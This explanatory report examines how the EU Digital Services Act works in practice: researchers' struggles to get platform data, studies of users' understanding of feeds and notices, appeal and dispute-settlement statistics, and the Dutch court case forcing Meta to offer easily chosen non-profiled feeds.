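Under Article 40 of the DSA, researchers apply to the platform for public data, such as posts and view counts, and to a national regulator for internal data. Only applicants for internal data must belong to a research institution and publish their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025), so campaign groups can apply for public data.

*Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) reports that applicants for public data have met inconsistent forms, stalling by platforms and poor data. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), which draws on interviews with 19 researchers, also found significant difficulties.

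The DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory, a German project that Seiling coordinates, tracks applications that researchers report to it. *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, a July 2026 WIRED article, reports that platforms had approved 20 of 46 applications and rejected 14. TikTok had approved 11 of 13, while X had rejected 11 of 23. Because researchers report voluntarily, Seiling thinks the true rejection rate is probably higher. The tracker certainly misses many applications, since TikTok told WIRED that it had approved 130 EU applications in the second half of 2025 alone. TikTok didn't say how many it had rejected, so its figure doesn't show whether the true rejection rate is higher.

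Approval doesn't guarantee good data. Platforms mostly provide data through an API, which lets software request records directly. *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) used simulated accounts to collect everything that TikTok's main feed and Instagram's Explore page sent to a user's browser. The study gathered more than 4,000 posts, from TikTok during the 2024 US presidential election and from Instagram during the 2025 German election, and then requested the same posts through the platforms' research APIs.

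| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts available to researchers | about 75% | about 50% |
| Share of data fields available for those posts | 17% | 42% |
| Share of all the fields sent to users | about 13% | about 21% |

The last row is the product of the first two, assuming that the missing posts had about as many data fields as the others. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 fields, Meta's API offered 100, and the search page of Meta's research library showed 14.

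The field counts overstate the problem, because Bekavac and Mayer treat everything that reaches the user's device as public, including internal identification numbers that nobody sees on screen, and Meta could reasonably object to that. The missing posts are harder to excuse, since both feeds recommend only posts from public accounts. One reason for the gap on Instagram was that Meta's library left out accounts with too few followers, so researchers could not use it to study how small accounts fare in the rankings. Both companies have changed their definitions of public data several times since, so the percentages may be different now.

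Quotas also restrict researchers. TikTok allows 1,000 API requests a day, which it says can return up to 100,000 video and comment records. That would be plenty for repeating Bekavac and Mayer's comparison, but Duncan Allen of Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation, told WIRED that such caps can make it "impossible to study anything at scale".

The most direct way for researchers to check the data an API supplies is scraping, which means automatically collecting the same pages from the website. The terms of X, YouTube, Meta and TikTok prohibit this, according to Tech Policy Press. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* explains that the Commission's decision against X, which fined the company partly for obstructing researchers, confirms that platforms can't ban scraping by contract. X has until January 2027 to carry out its plan for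 complying with the decision, under the six-month deadline reported in Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

Going to court takes time that election researchers don't have. According to the WIRED article, Democracy Reporting International applied to X in April 2024 for data on political debate ahead of Germany's election. X refused in November, and the organisation sued in February 2025, the month of the vote. The organisation won, but X then refused to give it data for a study of Hungary's election. A Berlin court held that the organisation should have sued in Ireland, where X has its EU base, and it had to appeal to get that ruling reversed.

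### Researchers' requests for internal data

The route to non-public data opened on 29 October 2025. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi's team, two computer scientists and a lawyer at two Dutch universities, applied the day before, when the application portal went online. They wanted to know how people made money from political content on TikTok around the Romanian election. They asked for public posts that they couldn't get through TikTok's API, and for internal data such as reported content and the guidelines staff use to enforce the community standards. Those guidelines would show how far TikTok's practice departs from its published rules, something no outside test can establish.

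Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe the refusal that they received on 19 February 2026. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, found that they had failed five of the seven criteria:

- They hadn't proved their status as researchers.
- They hadn't elaborated enough on their independence from commercial interests.
- They hadn't shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.
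- They hadn't justified the data and the periods they asked for.
- They hadn't explained well enough what they would publish, given the data protection concerns.

Both scholars had permanent evidence of their status, since they work full time at universities, but the documents they sent weren't in one of the Irish regulator's official languages. They had applied through the Dutch regulator, assuming that Dutch administrative law would apply. But the Dutch assessment was a non-binding opinion, and the decision fell under Irish law because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland. WIRED wrongly reported that TikTok had denied the request. The error matters for anyone counting refusals, because a regulator's refusal is evidence about the access procedure and the application, and doesn't show whether TikTok would have complied.

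Goanta and Iamnitchi put much of the blame on themselves. They had applied before the regulators published their guidance, and treated the application like a bid for research funding rather than a legal procedure. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. That is sensible advice, but it favours large universities. If this team failed even though two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, a small research group has little chance without help.

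Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The subjects included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had obtained access, though a Commission official said the regulators were getting closer. In mid-September, nearly eleven months after the route for vetted researchers opened, Bruns reported that regulators still hadn't approved any application.

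These 49 applications are separate from the 46 in the Collaboratory's figures, where platforms' approvals and rejections show how they handle requests for public data. The 49 were waiting for regulators, so the lack of approvals is not yet evidence that platforms refuse to hand over internal data.

Part of the delay comes from how the DSA distributes the work. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) shows that the Irish regulator is responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time. It has to judge the researchers' security, the link to systemic risks and the company's objections, and researchers need a separate application for each platform. After approval, the platform can still ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. The regulator can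 also withdraw access later if the researchers no longer meet the conditions, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq.

Applicants must also name specific data without knowing what the company holds. Goanta and colleagues call this a standoff, because the company still expects them to be specific. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of their data to help with this, but Weller called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial. For example, researchers want the results of experiments in which platforms test new features on some of their users, but a platform could hold thousands of these results and list none of them.

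Even the word "data" is open to dispute, since neither the DSA nor the 2025 rules define it. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies exploit this by treating data as ready-made, anonymous, aggregated figures. Under that interpretation, a researcher could get the number of accounts a platform hid from search last year but not its instructions to staff on when to hide them.

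If the first approvals come, other researchers may find the results hard to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that the contracts will probably bar a team from showing the data to anyone outside it, including the reviewers of its papers. They suggest that journals may need new forms of review. Until those exist, readers would have to trust the team's account of TikTok's logs, much as they now have to trust an auditor's.

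## What users notice, understand and do

TikTok's internal logs could show researchers how many people opened the page that explains its feed, but not whether they understood or believed it. Studies of users often blur four outcomes that need separate measures. Awareness means knowing that software chooses the posts, or that a right exists. Comprehension means being able to work out what an explanation implies. Trust means believing the explanation, and action means doing something, such as changing a setting or complaining.

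### Measuring four different things

| Outcome | Usual measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Survey question, such as whether anything decides the order of posts | The question can give the answer away |
| Comprehension | Test in which people use the explanation, for instance to predict what the feed will show next | Some people already know the app and would pass without the explanation |
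| Trust | Survey ratings, or interviews about why someone believes an explanation | People can trust a false explanation |
| Action | Usage log, or an experiment that shows different screens to different people | A tap doesn't show what the person expected to happen |

Interviews can reveal how people reason, including mistakes a survey writer wouldn't think of, but 30 interviews can't show how common a mistake is. An interface experiment can show that a new button changed what people did, because researchers choose at random who sees it.

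Many studies ask people to rate how well they understood an explanation instead of testing their comprehension. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate how well they understood everyday objects such as zips and flush toilets, and people lowered their ratings after trying to explain step by step how the objects worked. People who rate an explanation of a feed don't have to explain how the feed works, so they may overrate their understanding. They can also miss omissions. Members of the public gave Booking a middling mark on paid ranking, though lawyers found that Booking hadn't explained it.

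High trust isn't necessarily a good result either. In a 2016 experiment, René Kizilcec varied how much he told 103 students on an online course about the algorithm that adjusted their grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of the adjustment. Adding more detail to the explanation lowered their trust again. So a trust score depends partly on whether people liked the outcome. It also doesn't measure whether an explanation is true, since people could have trusted TikTok's false ones just as much.

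### Who knows that software chooses

In 2015, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 of them didn't know an algorithm filtered their feed. Some had blamed friends for going quiet when Facebook was hiding their posts. Anne-Britt Gran and colleagues (2021) surveyed people in Norway, one of the world's most connected countries, and 61% reported little or no awareness of algorithms. Awareness differed by age and education, among other things.

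Kelley Cotter and Bianca Reisdorf (2020) found that people in the United States with more education knew more about how search engines work, as did people who searched often and for many purposes. This is discouraging for a law that relies on explanations, because the people who most need an explanation are the least likely to have the background to understand it.

The Norwegian survey asked people to rate their own awareness. A Dutch survey of 2,106 people, by Brahim Zarouali and colleagues (2021), is better evidence because it checked for specific false beliefs about algorithms in the media. False beliefs were more common among older people, people with less education, women, and people who relied on friends and family for information. They were less common among people who had learned at school or from their own experience online.

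All of these surveys are at least five years old. General awareness has probably risen since then, as people now often talk about "the algorithm", but the gaps are less likely to have closed. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found in 2023 that 56% of people aged 16 to 74 had at least basic digital skills, ranging from 28% in Romania to 83% in the Netherlands. A user panel recruited in Amsterdam could understand an explanation that many people in Bucharest would not, so any test of "intelligible" language should report results by age, education and country.

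### Reading terms and finding controls

Article 27 puts the explanation of a feed in the platform's terms, where few users are likely to read it. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of people shopping for software online. One or two in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part.

Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested something closer to social media by asking 543 students to join an invented network called NameDrop. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes around half an hour to read. The terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed the clause. Students signing up for a study may be more careless than someone opening a business account, but the effect is large enough to draw a conclusion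 anyway.

For *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025) interviewed 30 people who used Facebook for at least two hours a day. Most wanted an explanation when something unfamiliar appeared in their feed, and wanted to know how Facebook was using their data. They asked for short, non-technical wording and some control over both the recommendations and the explanations. People in the trial interviews did not understand the word "explainability", so the researchers talked about "hints" and "reasoning" instead.

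Most of the 30 interviewees had never come across such explanations. The interviewers asked them to imagine the effect, and they expected it to be positive. Their answers are decent evidence of what heavy users would like, but very weak evidence of what they would read. The study cites web pages its researchers looked up in November 2022, so the interviews may well predate the DSA's rules for feeds.

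The interviewees wanted an explanation when something surprised them, but platforms rarely gave one then. Of the explanations and controls that Guo and Wei recorded, only 9% both appeared next to the content and let the user do something. Only 2% of those for recommendations offered any way to contest the decision, compared with 31% of those for moderation. In *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, Reviglio and Fabbri looked at Meta's and TikTok's controls in late 2024 and found mostly filters for words and hashtags. They also warned that users may never notice or use better controls.

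The DSA doesn't require platforms to publish how many people choose the non-profiled feed, and the number would be hard to interpret if they did. While Meta's apps kept returning people to the profiled feed, someone who switched away every morning and was back on it by lunchtime could be counted as a user of either. Some people also know about the option and don't want it. In an experiment during the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, and those users spent much less time on the apps. They may have found the chronological feed boring, or it may have freed them to do something else.

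A useful figure would therefore count only people who know that the option exists. If 2% of users choose it and only 4% have heard of it, half of those who know about it want it, whereas if everyone has heard of it, hardly anyone does.

### A feed with more controls

To get around the platforms' secrecy, Fabbri and three colleagues built their own short-video service using YouTube clips. It offered three levels of control. The lowest let users like or dislike a video, give it up to five stars, and say why they disliked it. The middle level showed their ten preferred topics in a pie chart, with sliders to change them. The highest let them choose the mix of videos from a personalised algorithm and from a list of popular ones, and how far the algorithm's choices should stray from their known tastes.

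After each rating, the system updated the user's score for each topic:

$$\text{new score} = 0.9 \times \text{old score} + 0.1 \times \text{rating} \times \text{topic's share of the video}$$

Five stars counted as a rating of 2, four stars as 1, and one star as −2. If a user had a score of 0.30 for cooking and gave five stars to a video entirely about cooking, the score rose to 0.27 + 0.20 = 0.47. One star lowered it to 0.07. Watching at least three-quarters of the video without pressing anything raised it to 0.37, the same as giving four stars.

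The first study recruited 40 people through personal contacts and kept the data from 33, all but one aged between 20 and 30. Each saw ten rounds of ten videos. In the fifth and sixth rounds, highlighted boxes prompted them to try the controls. Afterwards, 27 of the 33 said they were willing to use such controls, and 24 said the controls helped them understand how the recommendations worked.

The logs showed that people tried the controls at first, used them less as the rounds went by, used them more when the boxes appeared, and then used them less again. What people said they liked didn't always match what they did. They rated the five-star scale poorly, yet in the later rounds they used it nearly as often as the topic sliders, which they rated highly. The sliders were also the control that most people named as their least favourite. Fabbri concludes that people like having controls but tend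 not to engage with them. The 33 users were young and mostly well informed, so they probably engaged more than most people would.

For the second study, Fabbri improved the interface and paid 20 YouTube users living in the EU to watch 70 videos each. Ten worked alone, and the researcher was there to explain things to the other ten. The next table gives the share who agreed with each statement.

| Statement | Agreed |
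|---|---|
| I understand how the recommendation process works | 75% |
| I got better at recognising how recommendations direct my attention | 70% |
| I felt empowered to influence the recommendations | 65% |
| After I used the controls, the videos changed as I expected | 50% |
| The controls helped me avoid content I don't want | 45% |
| The controls showed me more of what I prefer | 40% |

Fifteen of the 20 participants said they understood the process (the first statement), but only ten found that the feed did what they expected (the fourth). The gap could be due to chance in so small a sample, or to a weak algorithm, which can surprise even people who understand it. But the fourth statement is the closest the survey comes to a comprehension test, and the answers to it suggest weaker understanding than the answers to the first.

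The guided group gave more positive answers than the unguided group on every general question. Fabbri suggests that they may have learned more, or may have been telling the researcher what they thought he wanted to hear. None of the questions could distinguish between these explanations. The logs also help explain why one unguided participant replied "neutral" to most questions about particular features. That participant had used the controls only 17 times, and had opened the advanced pages only for the last two.

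Fabbri's team built the system, so they knew exactly how it worked, which no outsider knows about TikTok. They could have asked users, "You watch a cooking video to the end and press nothing. Does the system treat that as a sign that you like cooking?" The correct answer is yes, and anyone who says no has misunderstood something important, whatever they ticked in the survey. A question like this would be easy to add to a third study.

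### Asking ordinary people to identify a crime

Users need to know the law to exercise some of their rights. Under Article 16 of the DSA, someone who reports illegal content should give a "sufficiently substantiated explanation" of why it is illegal. Marie-Therese Sekwenz, Ben Wagner and Simon Parkin (2025) studied the platforms' reporting tools, and their paper's title includes the objection that it is "unwise to expect the user to know the law".

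A post that calls a user a thief may be defamation, harassment, an insult (a crime in Germany but not everywhere), or merely rude. The reporting form may make her choose between illegal content and a breach of the platform's rules, although the post could be both. Her choice affects which rights she has and which statistics include her report. If she chooses wrongly, the company will count her report in the wrong category, and a researcher may blame the company for the error.

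HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested these reporting and complaint routes. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament, gives the main results. Even after HateAid had used every available remedy, platforms removed only 57% of the content it had reported as illegal. Its internal complaints to platforms succeeded in 24% of cases in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. HateAid chose the posts and judged them illegal itself, so the platforms may dispute some of them. But its staff know the law far better than most users, so most users presumably do no better.

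### Complaints inside the platform

Many people complain when their posts disappear. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users had appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems, and the platforms had reversed 30% of them.

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the very large services' standardised reports for the second half of 2025 and gets a higher figure. The companies fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of the 45.3 million decisions for which they disclosed the outcome, or 39.1%.

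| Service | Complaints (millions) | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 0.51 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.26 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 0.43 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.41 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 0.13 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.01 | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17.82 | Not disclosed |

The smaller network Tumblr approved 42% of its users' appeals, according to its owner, Automattic, or 47% without the duplicates.

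People mostly complain when they think the company got it wrong, so the reversal rate for complaints can't be read as the error rate for all decisions. In one half-year, TikTok reported 259 million restrictions made on its own initiative under its terms, and it reversed about 7.1 million decisions. If all the complaints concerned those restrictions, TikTok has admitted to a mistake in about 2.8% of the restrictions. The true share of mistakes could be much higher, since many wronged users never complain. SHEIN's 93.5% reversal rate could reflect very poor moderation, or sellers getting their listings back by sending a missing document.

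YouTube's 9.6% is also ambiguous, because its first decisions may be unusually accurate or its reviewers may be unusually reluctant to overturn them. YouTube also stopped handling complaints from people it judged had repeatedly filed unfounded ones, which Article 23 permits. It imposed 1.5 million of these suspensions in six months, about one for every five complaints it received. People who lose the right to complain are not counted in the next report's totals.

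A complaint doesn't show that the person understood the notice. In 2019 Shagun Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed, and 37% didn't understand why.

### What a small number of complaints means

TikTok received about six complaints for every 100 restrictions it imposed on its own initiative, while Snapchat received fewer than one. Snapchat's users may be happier with its decisions, may not know that they can object, or may not care because much of what people post there disappears within a day.

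The number of complaints alone isn't enough to compare platforms. For example, two hypothetical platforms might each remove a million posts and receive the same number of complaints from people whose posts they removed wrongly.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed wrongly | 20,000 (2%) | 200,000 (20%) |
| Wronged users who notice and know they can complain | 18,000 (90%) | 60,000 (30%) |
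| Of those, users who complain | 9,000 (50%) | 9,000 (15%) |

Platform B makes ten times as many mistakes as Platform A but looks identical. A regulator could tell them apart by drawing a random sample of removals, having independent reviewers judge each one, and asking the affected users whether they saw the notice and knew what they could do. The regulator needs the review to identify wrong removals and the survey to learn why nobody objected to them.

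Some people can't object to a platform's decision because they are never told about it. X never told Danny Mekić that it had hidden his account, so anyone using its complaint figures to measure satisfaction would have counted him as satisfied.

Reporting tools that are hard to use also lower the number of complaints. In early December 2026, Meta committed to making it easier to report content on Facebook and Instagram and to challenge Meta's decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). A rise in Meta's complaint count next year could therefore be good news. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) calls the changes superficial and notes that the problem of wrongful account suspensions remains unsolved.

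### Cases outside the platform

Users who lose an internal complaint, or who don't trust the company to judge itself, can go to an out-of-court settlement body, but very few do. The very large services reported 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 1,800 internal complaints they had turned down.

The number of disputes is growing quickly, though. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) records 43,000 disputes received by the Dublin body from October 2025 to September 2026. Roughly 15,000 of these came in the first six months, according to its previous figures, which leaves about 28,000 for the second six. Where its staff could see the content, they overturned the platform's decision 74% of the time.

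Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, explains what such percentages leave out. The centre made 10,285 decisions:

- 1,714 overturned the platform after staff had reviewed the content
- 1,193 upheld the platform after a review
- 7,378 went to the user by default, because the platform never sent the content

The platform therefore lost 59% of the reviewed cases and 88% of all cases. The second figure mostly reflects whether companies respond to the centre, because users win by default when they don't. Defaults were especially common for suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review fewer than 150. It overturned about a third of those, well below the rate for posts, so most of the suspended users who won by default may not have been in the right.

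In the year to September 2026, the centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two. YouTube, which Google owns, told Courthouse News that it had refused earlier requests because the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, and that it wouldn't share users' data without a GDPR-compliant agreement. That's a legitimate concern, but the other platforms found ways to send at least some content, and the person whose video is at stake has asked for the review.

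Users who win a case before a dispute settlement body often see no change, because the body's decisions don't bind the platform. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives figures from User Rights, a Berlin settlement body. TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta in about 13%. Of the complainants who challenged TikTok, 69% got what they wanted, compared with 53% for LinkedIn and fewer than 7% for Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which earns fees from disputes, but it's hard to see why that would make Meta look so much worse than TikTok.

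The cases that dispute bodies reject are some of the best evidence of what users understand, because they come from people acting on their own behalf. User Rights received 8,749 cases and declared 4,281 inadmissible, about half of these because the dispute fell outside Article 21. Nearly half of the disputes sent to Appeals Centre Europe in the year to March 2026 were also ineligible, partly because the centre has chosen not to take cases about copyright, impersonation or hacked accounts. Still, thousands of people submitted disputes after misunderstanding what the process was for.

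Many other users never hear that they can take a dispute with a platform to an out-of-court body. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, complained that platforms made weak efforts to inform users about their rights, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025). The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which an outside contractor completed in 2026, lists how platforms tell users about these bodies as one of five problem areas.

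Platforms explain the growth in cases differently. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, point out that all eleven certified bodies are free to users, so filing a weak case costs nothing. The law allows a small fee, but users choose the body, and any body that charged would lose users to the others. In the experiment that inspired the system, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec found that outside review made platforms more accurate, but complainants had to pay a fee that was refunded only if they won, and the rulings were binding.

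The authors run a working group for platforms, which pay for every case, but they are right that a rise in free cases doesn't prove that moderation is getting worse. Organised groups also file in bulk, and Appeals Centre Europe attributes its record month in March 2026 to them. The argument doesn't explain why platforms lose most of the cases that reviewers can examine, even though weak cases should make platforms lose less often.

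### Does disclosure help at all?

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that forcing companies to inform people almost never works. Most people don't read disclosures because they have better things to do, and those who do read them usually lack the background to use them. Simplifying one disclosure doesn't help much, because the subject stays complicated and hundreds of other disclosures compete for the same attention. Lawmakers keep requiring disclosures because they cost the government nothing and offend few people, and so may skip more effective rules. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think people want advice from someone knowledgeable rather than data.

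Defenders of notice blame poor design. Ryan Calo argued in 2012 that critics had condemned notice in general because of bad notices. Florian Schaub and colleagues (2015) described the choices designers have, including when a notice appears and whether people can act on it immediately. A layered notice gives the main point first, with the details one tap away, and a timely notice appears when the person has a decision to make.

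The critics are right about explanations in the terms. One or two readers in a thousand are too few to hold a platform to account, and plainer text won't help people who never open it. Experts and campaigners do read the terms, and some have exposed problems at companies. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider could fairly say this supports their view, because those readers then act as the kind of advisers the two recommend.

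Feeds are harder to judge because platforms have hardly tried layered, timely notices on them. Fabbri's highlighted boxes are the closest thing to a trial, and their effect lasted little longer than the boxes stayed on screen. A defender could say that timely notices are supposed to work this way. A critic could reply that people will come to dismiss a notice that has to keep interrupting them, as they do cookie banners.

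The statement of reasons is the defenders' best case, because it arrives just after something has happened to the reader, concerns one decision, and should say what to do next. In another 2019 study, of 32 million Reddit posts, Jhaver and colleagues found that people who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Moderators chose whom to give explanations to, so the two groups may have differed from the start, but the study at least measured behaviour rather than opinions. The 45 million complaints are weaker support than they look, because several platforms let people appeal long before the DSA, and an appeal button with no reasons attached might have produced most of them.

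Platforms are best placed to test whether a more specific notice helps users decide when to complain, because they routinely test different screens on their users. A platform could send half of the users whose posts it removes its standard sentence and the other half a notice that names the rule and quotes the offending words. Independent reviewers could then check a sample of removals in each group to see which posts broke the rules. A better notice should bring more complaints from people whose posts broke no rule and fewer from people whose posts did, so the total number of complaints might not change and would be the wrong measure.

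## What regulators and courts have found

No law requires platforms to test their notices this way or to publish the results. But the European Commission can demand a platform's internal documents and data, and a judge can order a company to redesign a screen. Their final decisions bind the company, unlike research findings.

### How the Commission reaches a decision

A case against a very large service usually starts with a request for information and can end years later in court. Outsiders see only part of the evidence at each stage.

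| Stage | What happens | What the public can usually read |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The Commission asks the company for documents, data or explanations | At most, an announcement of the subject |
| Formal proceedings | The Commission names the duties it suspects the company of breaching | A press release listing the suspicions |
| Preliminary findings | The Commission sends its case to the company, which can read the file and reply | A press release summarising the case |
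| Commitments | The company offers changes and the Commission makes them binding, without deciding whether the company broke the law | The promised changes |
| Non-compliance decision | The Commission finds a breach and can impose a fine | The main content, without confidential passages |
| Court challenge | The company asks the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice | A summary of the company's arguments, then the judgment |

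Most of the evidence stays in a case file that the company can read but the public can't. When the European Commission issued preliminary findings on the design of Instagram and Facebook in July 2026, it listed its sources, including Meta's risk assessments, internal data and replies to requests for information, but readers couldn't check any of this evidence.

A preliminary finding is a regulator's accusation, made before the company has presented its defence. When the European Commission (2026) accused Meta in April 2026 of failing to keep children under 13 off its apps, it said the findings did not prejudge the outcome. Headlines often omit this distinction. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act* covers preliminary findings from October 2025 and reports that Meta denied any breach. A researcher who built a dataset from headlines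 would record unproven breaches as established.

Court challenges can add years. The fashion retailer Zalando contested its designation as a very large platform, lost in the General Court in September 2025 and appealed. According to Peers, the appeal was still pending in October 2026. Amazon also challenged its designation and won an interim order delaying its duty to publish information about advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned the order.

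### Bits of Freedom against Meta

A national court can act much faster. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, recounts that in April 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other European organisations complained to the Irish regulator that Meta stopped people from keeping a non-profiled feed as their default. The regulator passed part of the complaint to the Commission. The Dutch government then fell, and the country prepared to vote on 29 October.

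In *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement* (Jahangir, 2025), Rejo Zenger of Bits of Freedom explained why the group turned to a Dutch court. A Commission decision would apply across Europe but could take months, while a Dutch court could rule before the election, though only for the Netherlands. The group served its summons on 8 September, and the Amsterdam District Court ruled 24 days later, on 2 October, in summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent matters. The ruling is provisional, and a full trial could still reach a different result.

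Bits of Freedom's evidence was mostly what anyone could see on a phone. Its *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), an extract from the summons, describes where each app put the option to change feeds and when it reset the user's choice. On Instagram, people who had chosen the chronological feed had to return to the profiled one to read their direct messages. According to the extract, X, Bluesky and LinkedIn already had settings that kept the user's choice.

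Judges in Amsterdam went through Meta's apps screen by screen to assess whether users could directly and easily reach a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* summarises their conclusions.

| Screen | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home, iPhone app and website | Passed | Users could switch from "For You" to "Following" on the spot |
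| Instagram home, Android app | Failed | The switch was behind the Instagram logo |
| Instagram comments | Passed | Users could switch to "Latest" |
| Instagram Reels (short videos) | Failed | The switch was behind a label or appeared only after a swipe |
| Facebook home | Failed | Users had to go through a separate menu |
| Facebook comments | Passed | Users could switch from "Most relevant" to "Latest" |
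| Facebook Reels | Failed | No non-profiled version existed |

Counting taps would not have predicted these results. On Android, tapping the logo revealed the options, but nothing on the screen indicated this. Facebook's chronological feeds were behind two menu choices, which would fit the "two taps" that the data protection authorities suggest for privacy information. Facebook still failed because Article 27(3) requires the control to be in the section where the ranking appears.

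Both apps also failed to keep a user's choice of a non-profiled feed. Meta's design in effect treated moving to another part of the app as going back to the profiled feed. According to DSA Observatory, the judges found it implausible that users who move around an app are deliberately undoing their earlier choice.

Bits of Freedom also argued that Meta names only some of its ranking signals and gives no reasons for their relative importance, the same gap that Fabbri found in Instagram's system cards. The court declined to order fuller explanations in a fast-track case, or to make Meta label its feeds as profiled. So no court has settled that part of Article 27 in this dispute.

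The court gave Meta two weeks to fix the rest, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

### Meta's defence and the appeal

Meta argued that any order should lapse after the election, because the matter would then no longer be urgent, and claimed that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. If the court had accepted both arguments, it would have had nothing left to enforce. DSA Observatory concludes that Meta never intended to comply, but that goes too far, since defendants often make inconsistent arguments in case one of them works.

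Meta also said that the Commission and European regulators should decide such questions, not national courts. Its concern about consistency was reasonable, because 27 countries could end up with 27 versions of the same feed. Zenger replied that the DSA has no hierarchy of enforcement, so a Dutch case doesn't stop the Commission from acting.

Meta appealed and asked the court to suspend the order until 31 January 2026. It argued that the changes affected the core of both apps, needed testing for privacy and security, and required approval from Apple and Google (Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2025). Bits of Freedom suggested a temporary fix, but the judges thought it would save little time and carry much greater risks. On 28 October they suspended the order until 31 December. The Dutch election, which was the reason for the urgent case, took place the next day with the old design still in place.

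Meta told the court that it had made the changes on 6 January 2026, a little over three months after the first ruling. Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* (2026) says the new option began on 1 January and that the changes covered most, but not all, of what the court had ordered.

About 4% of users would not see the changes until mid-March, because Meta was still dealing with bugs. If the share was the same on both apps, this was nearly 400,000 of Facebook's 9.9 million Dutch users and about 330,000 of Instagram's 8.2 million. If Meta had left out users at random, someone checking its compliance in February with ten accounts would have had only a 34% chance of finding at least one on the old version (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34). They would have needed 74 accounts for a 95% chance.

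On 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order against Meta and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). It found that the case had remained urgent after the election. The court didn't re-examine whether Meta had broken the DSA because Meta had withdrawn its objections on that point, though Meta still disagreed and planned to argue it in full proceedings.

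At €100,000 a day, the penalties would have reached their original limit after 50 days. If the 4% count as a failure to comply fully, Meta would have reached that limit on 19 February and paid no further penalties for continued delay.

Bits of Freedom lost a cross-appeal about the small "v" beside "For You" on the iPhone. It argued that users wouldn't recognise the symbol as a way to the other feed, but the judges found it plausible that people know it as a drop-down menu. The judgment mentions no test with users, and a one-minute test with each of 50 people would have been better evidence. The judges also didn't consider whether Meta may remove functions from the non-profiled feed, because Bits of Freedom had not based a claim on that complaint.

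Bits of Freedom announced on 21 May 2026 that Meta had then taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. That court checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly and doesn't reassess the facts. DSA Observatory thinks a win for Bits of Freedom could set an important precedent on Articles 27 and 38. But Meta had dropped its objections on the substance before the appeal hearing, so the Supreme Court may have little reason to say what those articles require.

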